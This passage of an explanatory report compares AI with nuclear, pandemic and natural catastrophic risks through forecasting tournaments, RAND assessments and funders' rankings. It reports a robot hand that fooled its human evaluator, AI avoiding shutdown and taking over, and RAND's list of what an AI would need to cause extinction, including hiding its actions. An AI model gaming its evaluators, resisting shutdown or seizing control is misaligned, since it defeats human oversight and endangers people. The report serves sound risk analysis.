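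In relative terms, the two groups differed most on extinction by an engineered pathogen, where the experts' median was a hundred times higher. Many forecasters saw little military use for a weapon that nobody can aim. Two of the biological-risk experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no state or other group would kill more than 100,000 people with a bioweapon by 2050, yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If they were thinking of AI, some of the risk in the pathogen row is also AI risk.

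AI's rank also depends on the date. The next table gives the median for AI first and the median for nuclear weapons second.

| AI / nuclear weapons | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% / 0.5% | 0.73% / 1.83% | 2.13% / 4% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.35% / 1% | 5% / 3.4% | 12% / 8% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% / 0.001% | 0.03% / 0.01% | 0.38% / 0.074% |
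| Extinction, experts | 0.02% / 0.02% | 1.1% / 0.12% | 3% / 0.55% |

In 2022, neither group ranked AI above nuclear weapons for the years up to 2030. AI leads on extinction risk only in the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, which nobody can check for decades.

Both groups in the tournament agreed with Ord that AI was the most likely of these hazards to end humanity, but by a much smaller margin. Ord's figure for AI was a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, while for each group it was about five times. He also rated engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, but superforecasters did the opposite.

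Participants also said how they would divide three resources between the hazards: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. After the tournament, superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but was more underfunded at the time. Someone who thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as an AI catastrophe could therefore still want the next dollar to go to AI.

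### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that debate would bring superforecasters and experts closer to agreement, but it hardly changed their forecasts, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. On engineered pathogens, the two groups moved apart. Between the first survey and the last, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly, although half of the 14 biological-risk experts did not answer the last survey.

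Some of the reasons were practical. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, former participants described slow replies, hasty notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions when a few mattered most. McCluskey, whom *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length, also noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, and reported that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype.

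About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading risk. The organisers had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so the experts do not represent their fields as a whole. Superforecasters may have the opposite bias, because they earned their reputations by answering questions about the next two years, a period over which the world usually changes little.

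Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. Four months of argument should have changed participants' minds if they had weighed the evidence impartially. The result is less surprising if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when no outcome will prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long-run risk from AI.

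Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. If so, a person's total risk estimate would depend heavily on temperament or worldview, while the order of the hazards could stay much the same.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, gives only weak support to the lower numbers. Among AI experts who ranked in the top fifth, the median for extinction by AI was 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts overall. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, it was 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters overall. But only five AI experts were in the top fifth. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community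 whose members often discuss forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

### The roots of the disagreement about AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, more time and a single topic. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

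The sceptics and the concerned group each forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of those in the concerned group who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4's release rather than the sceptics' arguments.

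The organisers tested four explanations for the gap. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had failed to engage with each other's arguments, since each could summarise the other's well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. A positive answer would still raise the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, but the sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance.

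The evidence was stronger for the other two explanations: different expectations about the more distant future and different views of how the world works. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups almost agreed about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad.

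The sceptics based their estimates on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often wiped out less intelligent ones. This is close to Ord's argument from human dominance, so people who find that argument unpersuasive are unlikely to accept his estimate.

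Many sceptics thought the danger was real, and some called even a 1% risk high. Given the agreement about the risk over a thousand years, whether AI deserves priority now depends partly on whether the danger will arrive this century or several centuries later, when people would have had much longer to prepare.

### How accurate the short-run forecasts were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, counting different dates for the same topic as separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' accuracy on these questions. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the average participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the existing trend would continue.

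Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The next table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved. MATH contains competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
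| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave these outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because the same general improvement in AI lies behind all of them. The evidence therefore favours the experts by a ratio much closer to that for a single result than to the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give. It also concerns only who better understood the speed of AI progress, which is only one part of the case for extinction.

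A survey that participants took after the tournament gives an idea of how large that part is. It asked for the chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction by AI before 2100. The assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who assumed AGI therefore still gave half the figure that experts gave without assuming it. Someone who corrected the superforecasters for underestimating AI progress could reasonably multiply their extinction figure by four or five, but it would still be lower than the experts'. AGI much earlier than 2070 might raise the figure further, because society would have less time to prepare. Superforecasters had given only a 1% chance that AGI would exist by 2030, and experts 9%.

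The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about clean technology, which is a reason not to trust experts more in every field. Both groups expected too much progress on clean technology. The experts in that field predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did.

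The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks. The results so far therefore give no good reason to prefer either group's extinction figures.

### Metaculus users and the public

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, have estimated the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, they put the risk from all causes at 30% in the summer of 2022, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. The essay suggests that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk. By July 2023 the total had risen to 38%. The estimated risk from AI had risen from 6% to 15%, while the risk from everything else had stayed about the same.

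In 2022 Metaculus users and the superforecasters agreed fairly well about AI's share of the total risk, which was about a fifth on Metaculus and slightly under a quarter in the tournament. They disagreed mainly about how dangerous the century would be. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, AI's share on Metaculus had doubled to about two-fifths. In May 2023 the Institute asked a few tournament participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not.

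The Institute also surveyed 478 college graduates during the tournament. They gave nuclear weapons a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, close to the experts' 8%. But they put the chance of extinction at 2%, nearly four times the nuclear experts' estimate and 27 times the superforecasters'. They thought nuclear weapons were only five times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill almost everyone, a smaller gap than the forecasters saw.

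Answers from the public also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked people for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought percentages lead people to pick a number between 1 and 99. Another comment suggested that showing people many examples of very unlikely events would affect their answers more than switching to odds. An employee of the Institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected than the public, but nobody in the discussion knew how much less. An effect of this size makes the public's percentages almost useless as measures of risk and casts some doubt on very low figures from anyone. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions where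 the true probability is between 20% and 80%.

In a newer survey, the public seemed less worried about AI than specialists were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave the highest median for this much smaller kind of disaster, at 70%, compared with 62% for AI experts and 35% for the public.

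### How the forecasts had changed by 2026

The same 2026 survey used the tournament's definition of catastrophe but asked people to assume either slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, compared with 15% for all causes in the rapid case. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total. The median share was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. By these estimates, AI poses more risk than all other hazards combined if progress is rapid, but less if it is slow.

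Experts who gave AI a large share of the total risk argued that it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Some thought the non-AI hazards were substantial in their own right. The disagreement is partly about classification, because a war or pandemic that AI helped to start could be counted either as an AI catastrophe or as a war or pandemic.

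The tournament's AI experts gave 12% in 2022 without assuming rapid progress, while the 2026 experts gave 10% even when they assumed it. The lower 2026 figure does not show that experts have become less worried, because the two panels had different members and the 2022 group had strong links to effective altruism.

### What happens when the threshold is lower

Some 2026 figures for AI catastrophe are far higher because they use a much lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial loss, or did comparable damage to something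 less tangible, such as democracy.

Assuming nobody took further measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack or weapons design. With practical safety measures in place, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

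The table compares this with expert forecasts that use other thresholds.

| Experts | What counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Institute survey | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid progress |
| 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.35% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
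| 2026 Institute survey | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |

The Delphi study's death threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 times lower than the tournament's, and a purely financial loss can also qualify. An expert could therefore give a 20% chance of a catastrophe by the Delphi definition and well under 1% by the tournament's without contradicting themselves.

The threshold is probably the main reason for the gap, but the methods differ too. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the Institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies, and that experts may have focused on the type of harm easiest to picture. The 24 risks also overlap. An AI that helps someone design a bioweapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons,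 so adding the probabilities would count some disasters twice.

The Delphi study ranks AI risks only against one another. Other hazards would also get high figures at its death-toll threshold, since Covid-19 exceeded it several times over. Respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey rated natural pandemics far more likely than AI to reach that threshold.

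## RAND's assessment for the US government and other institutional comparisons

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered the government to assess the main threats to civilisation. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published the resulting comparison of six hazards in October 2024. Unlike Ord and the organisers of the forecasting tournament, RAND's researchers chose not to base their comparison on probabilities, and they did not rank the hazards.

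### What Congress asked for

The Act is now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Ord's definition. A global catastrophic risk is one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum death toll. An AI takeover that left most people alive would therefore be a global catastrophe under the Act but not an existential one.

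In the Act, Congress required expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether risk will rise or fall over ten years. It also required separate estimates of the likelihood and consequences of the most worrying threats, where such estimates are "reasonably feasible and credible". The Act also requires the government to plan for civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, whatever the cause.

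The Act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and "emerging technologies". It does not mention AI, but the Department of Homeland Security included AI by name when it commissioned the study. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work on catastrophic risk, the department based its own assessment on RAND's.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* presents the Act as a blueprint for other countries and says that no government yet studies these risks systematically. The Act requires a new report only every ten years, which is often enough for supervolcanoes but very slow for AI.

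### How RAND compared the six hazards

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews research published between January 2013 and September 2023. For each hazard, it assesses the possible harm, the likelihood, how the risk will change over the next decade and the quality of the evidence. It counts deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and reduced human capability as harms. Reduced human capability covers losses of health, social ties and control over one's own life, so a disaster could count as a catastrophe even if it killed relatively few people.

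| Hazard | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, by an unknown amount | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | A 3-kilometre object about every 10 million years | Constant or decreasing | Craters and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increasing | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
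| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely, more than 4°C under 1% | Increasing | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades and tipping points |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Increasing | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Constant | Clear that they happen, weak on when, where and with what global effects |

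The likelihoods in the table measure different things. The asteroid and volcano figures are rates of physical events, the climate figures are for temperatures, and the nuclear range is for a war with any outcome. None of these is the probability of a global catastrophe. Over 30 years, RAND's rates imply about a 1 in 500 chance of a super-eruption and a 1 in 330,000 chance of an impact by a 3-kilometre object, but no similar calculation is possible for AI.

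Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. First, the evidence is too thin for many of the hazards. Expert estimates can sometimes make up for missing data, but Willis and colleagues thought this would probably not work for risks that are very new or poorly understood. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They preferred to describe how each disaster might unfold, because this shows where people could step in to prevent it.

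Willis and colleagues call the risk from AI *deeply uncertain*, meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which models to use, what probabilities to put into them or how to value the outcomes. They also warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability, so their refusal to give a number for AI is no evidence that the risk is smaller than Ord thought.

This approach avoids false precision but gives a government little help in dividing a budget. Willis and colleagues accept that uncertainty about likelihood causes disagreement over priorities. Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk, but Willis and colleagues' main finding on it is only that it has been increasing and will probably keep increasing.

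RAND charted the hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is, instead of ranking them. Misaligned AGI is in the corner for global harm and weak evidence, opposite small asteroids, whose harm would be regional and is well understood. The chart shows what kind of planning each hazard needs, but not which one matters most. Some readers still wanted a ranking. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) used the assessment to draw his own chart of what to fear, and pointed out that RAND had not called climate change an existential risk.

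RAND's assessment is not entirely consistent. One table lists AI risk as increasing, while the text beside it describes the trend as too uncertain to determine. The two can be reconciled if RAND is fairly sure of the direction of the change but not its size. The summary also warns that ecological damage from nuclear war could cause human extinction, but the nuclear chapter concludes that extinction is unlikely with existing or foreseeable arsenals.

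### AI as an amplifier of other risks

RAND's AI chapter starts from the observation that AI, unlike an asteroid or a virus, has no physical effect of its own and does harm through the people and systems that use it. Willis and colleagues therefore treat it mainly as something that makes existing dangers worse. It can help people who want to cause a catastrophe, or influence important systems in ways that conflict with human goals.

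The second route does not require a superintelligence. Developers train AI systems to score well on a measurable target, which may differ from what people want. Willis and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that researchers trained to grab a ball, with a human observer judging its success through a camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball. AI systems can also fail when they meet conditions that were missing from their training data, or when an attacker tampers with those data. Because the systems' inner workings are hard to interpret, errors are difficult to find, and retraining does not always remove them.

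Willis and colleagues consider an accidental launch by a badly designed AI the least likely way that AI could cause a nuclear war. They think it much more likely that AI would mislead people. A warning system might wrongly report an incoming attack, and a leader might then order retaliation. Leaders might also start a war because they trusted AI too much, for example if they believed it could find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in time for a first strike. Even AI outside nuclear systems could add to the danger by making it easier to locate an enemy's weapons or deceive its commanders.

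On pandemics, the concern is that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and could give more people access to knowledge that once stayed inside supervised institutions. Willis and colleagues add that an attacker would still need equipment and practical skill to make a weapon. AI could also speed up vaccine development, so its net effect on pandemic risk is unclear.

An AI system could damage the environment if it pursued a goal that left out the value of nature. For instance, a system that maximised farm output might speed up deforestation. Willis and colleagues judge AI about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are without AI, a likelihood they already consider high. But better information could help people avoid environmental harm.

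The chapter's example of economic disruption is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in new software. AI could cause larger failures in financial markets, power grids or water systems, by accident or because attackers compromised it. In RAND's view, whether such a failure became a global catastrophe would depend on how fragile and interconnected those systems already were.

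Despite these routes, Willis and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that AI's effects on other hazards would cause a global catastrophe within the 30-year period, though they did not conclude that AI was safe. They also cited surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome such as extinction, but treated these as a record of what researchers believe and a reason to do more research.

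### Human disempowerment

The chapter separately covers *disempowerment*, in which people lose control of their future to AI. Most of Ord's AI estimate comes from this outcome, and RAND describes much the same argument for this risk.

Willis and colleagues said the likelihood of this happening over a century was unknowable, but they found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They also thought it unclear how a highly capable AI would cause a catastrophe, and described such scenarios as philosophical thought exercises.

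The 30-year claim is the weakest part of RAND's assessment. RAND supports it with two references, one about AI consciousness and the other about whether language models really gain new abilities suddenly. An AI system would not need to be conscious to take power, and gradual improvement could still make one very capable. RAND's literature search also ended in September 2023, before developers had turned language models into the agents that people use today. A lack of compelling evidence in that earlier literature is a poor reason to rule out disempowerment until the 2050s.

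The AI chapter may also understate the difference between amplifying a risk and creating one. If an AI system seized control by threatening to use nuclear weapons, any physical damage would come from the weapons, but measures against ordinary nuclear war might not prevent the takeover. Arms control and crisis hotlines, for example, depend on governments being in charge of the weapons.

### What RAND recommends

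For each hazard, RAND's researchers looked for ways to prevent the event, interrupt the process that leads to harm, reduce the damage and help people recover. For nuclear war, the options range from reducing international tension and the number of weapons to building shelters and storing food. For pandemics, they include safer laboratories, vaccines and faster development of treatments. Space agencies could try to deflect an asteroid, but nobody knows a credible way to stop a supervolcano from erupting, so the main options are warning, evacuation and recovery.

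For AI, the options are all about prevention and control:

- building safe and secure systems, and possibly pausing development until safety protocols exist
- keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions
- monitoring systems after release and keeping the ability to change or withdraw them

AI is the only one of the six hazards for which RAND lists no way to reduce the damage or recover afterwards. Willis and colleagues call recovery "not applicable" because the possible routes to catastrophe are so uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with their description of AI as an amplifier of other risks. If AI helped to start a nuclear war or a pandemic, the food stores and treatments they recommend elsewhere would be just as useful as if people had started it alone. Their reasoning fits an AI takeover better, because a hostile AI might prevent recovery.

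RAND recommends a portfolio of measures for the hazards as a group. Social resilience, capable government and civil defence would help against many of them, perhaps all, and could give some protection against unforeseen threats. Other measures, such as asteroid deflection, help against only one hazard. Since better research will not remove all the uncertainty, Willis and colleagues advise governments to choose plans that work tolerably well across many possible futures, rather than the best plan for one predicted future.

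RAND also recommends more federally funded research, wider international cooperation and detailed planning where the evidence is already good enough. The last recommendation could favour familiar hazards. A government can write an evacuation plan for a small asteroid now, but may need years of research before it knows what to plan for with AI. If officials mostly fund what they already know how to do, AI could receive less attention even if it poses the greater risk.

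### RAND's study of extinction by AI

The 2024 assessment left open what a very capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe. A smaller RAND team addressed part of that question in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

The team asked whether AI could kill every human if it tried, but did not estimate how likely it was to try. They started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They tested this against three means: nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate manipulation. Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be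 enough for the species to recover.

The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if every existing nuclear weapon were used. It considered engineered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, although some communities would isolate themselves and an AI would have to find a way to reach them. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but deliberately manipulating the climate on an industrial scale could. In every case, causing extinction would be extremely difficult, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

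An AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed

Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still rejects halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most dangerous greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. The last three would limit what a hostile AI could use, and would also help against threats from people.

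### The objection that RAND considered too few routes

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of these risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argued that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three means RAND had studied. It said RAND's researchers could not safely assume they had thought of everything, because they were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they were.

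The Observatory's second objection was that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way, perhaps with help from propaganda or paid human workers, could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

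A reader defended RAND in the comments below the reply. The reader argued that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question about methods of extinction, and that a critic who thought the list was too short should give an example of what was missing. The reader also doubted that gaining control would make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Someone replied that whoever controls a population can order some people to make weapons or to kill others, and has no need to hurry.

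The first objection is sound to a point, because checking three methods can show that extinction is possible but can't rule it out by other means. However, Vermeer did not claim that extinction was impossible, and two of his three cases left the possibility open. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) set out to classify a broader range of scenarios, including events that kill almost all humans as well as those that kill everyone. They present these scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

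The second objection matters more for ranking AI against other hazards. The example of Rotterdam shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extermination. It does not show that AI could take over, because Germany already had an army and an AI would first have to acquire comparable power. Ord counts a permanent loss of control as existential even if it leaves people alive. RAND's extinction study does not address that outcome, so its findings cannot be used to judge whether his 1 in 10 is too high.

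### AI beside other risks, or inside them

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence signed by hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". This puts AI in the same class as those two hazards but not above them. People who disagree widely about the probability of extinction from AI could therefore sign it, so it is good evidence that experts are concerned but poor evidence of how they rank the risks.

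A week later, *Existential Risk?*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed respect for many of the signatories but called for a conversation about realistic risks instead. Vermeer also said that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns to him than AI. Tangible hazards tend to have the best evidence, but tangibility is a poor guide to which hazards will do the most harm in future, since nuclear weapons, for example, were not tangible in 1935.

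The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that publishes regular reports on catastrophic risks, treats AI more narrowly than the statement does. Its 2026 report covers AI in military decision-making, which includes the false warnings and misplaced trust that RAND worried about. This topic would not naturally include a civilian system that escaped its developers' control. Academic work such as *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* also examines how AI could make nuclear escalation more likely.

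These framings lead to different policies. If AI is dangerous mainly because of how armed forces use it, governments can concentrate on rules for weapons and command systems. If AI itself could cause extinction, they also need to oversee the companies that develop it, including those with no military customers. RAND's amplifier model points to a third approach of checking the use of AI separately in each dangerous field.

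### How much governments should spend

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley try to settle a question that RAND left open, arguing that governments should spend far more on catastrophic risks even if they give no special weight to future generations. *Longtermism*, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, can seem to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government needs a different argument because voters would not accept those sacrifices.

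They use cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. It puts a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for them. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the *value of a statistical life* is $10 million. US agencies use figures of roughly this size or higher.

Shulman and Thornley project that a set of measures against nuclear, biological and AI risks would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to cut the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A simplified version of the calculation, for a US population of 330 million and a catastrophe that would kill all of them, looks like this:

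330 million people × 0.001 = 330,000 lives saved in expectation

$400 billion ÷ 330,000 lives = about $1.2 million per life

That is roughly an eighth of the $10 million value placed on a life in the example above. The calculation excludes people outside the United States and future generations. It also omits the discount that agencies apply to future benefits, which would make the programme look somewhat worse.

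Shulman and Thornley believe a policy based on this reasoning would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The main exceptions are measures such as refuges, which might allow a few survivors to rebuild civilisation but would do little for most people now alive. They suggest governments could still pay for some of these, because many citizens care about future generations and would contribute a modest amount.

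The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points. Willis and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities reliably, and the effect of a new programme is even harder to estimate than the risk itself. The share of the risk that the programme would have to remove depends on which forecast from the 2022 tournament is used. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, or about 0.13% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. A cut of 0.1 points would remove more than three-quarters of that risk, but only about an eighth of the risk implied by the experts' figure of 6%.

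However, the programme could pass the test with a much smaller effect. At $10 million per life, it would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.012 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the superforecasters' average risk per decade. A government could therefore spend more without first deciding whether Ord, the experts or the superforecasters were right about AI, provided it had good reason to think the money could cut the risk by about a tenth of the lowest estimate.

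## How 80,000 Hours and large funders weigh AI against other risks

Shulman and Thornley's test can justify a bigger budget for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show how to divide that budget among AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Careers advisers and charitable funders have to make that choice. 80,000 Hours has put AI first since 2016, and in 2025 it decided to focus almost entirely on AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, also treats AI as a leading risk but still spends heavily on other causes.

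### The ranking in late 2026

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person could do by working on them. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed its core problems in this order:

1. Loss of control of AI
2. Extreme concentration of power
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Great power conflict
5. Factory farming
6. Global health
7. Climate change

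80,000 Hours dropped climate change from its top group of problems in October 2024, as *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) explains. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), it moved nuclear war from its own entry into great power conflict and added the use of AI to seize power near the top.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes the first three problems in its ranking as nearly tied. AI fills the first two places partly because 80,000 Hours splits it into separate problems.

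The order depends on several assumptions that 80,000 Hours calls controversial, including that AGI could arrive very soon and that future generations matter. Someone who rejected all of them would rank factory farming and global health higher. But 80,000 Hours thinks AI and biological risks would plausibly still rank highest for someone who cared only about humans alive today and expected transformative AGI as soon as 2030.

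### The 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three main reasons for the change: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, people can still influence it before laws and norms settle, and 80,000 Hours is well placed to help more of them do so. The organisation called the decision a bet that might not succeed.

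80,000 Hours now does little or no research into careers unconnected with AI, though its old articles on other problems stay online. It judges new work by how much it would help AI go well, so a project on engineered pandemics can still qualify. All 12 newsletter posts it published between 24 September and 30 November 2026 were about AI.

The decision also affects how far readers can rely on the ranking. 80,000 Hours warns that its views on problems unrelated to AI rest on past research and are likely to go out of date. New evidence about climate change may not change the list as quickly as new evidence about AI can.

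### AGI may arrive soon

Joe Carlsmith led a team at Open Philanthropy that examined the beliefs behind the organisation's priorities. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of those beliefs: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." These are separate claims, since AI could arrive soon and transform the economy without causing a catastrophe.

If AGI is close, delaying safety research would be unusually harmful, because research finished after humans have lost control would be useless. By contrast, a food store built ten years late would still protect people from later volcanic eruptions.

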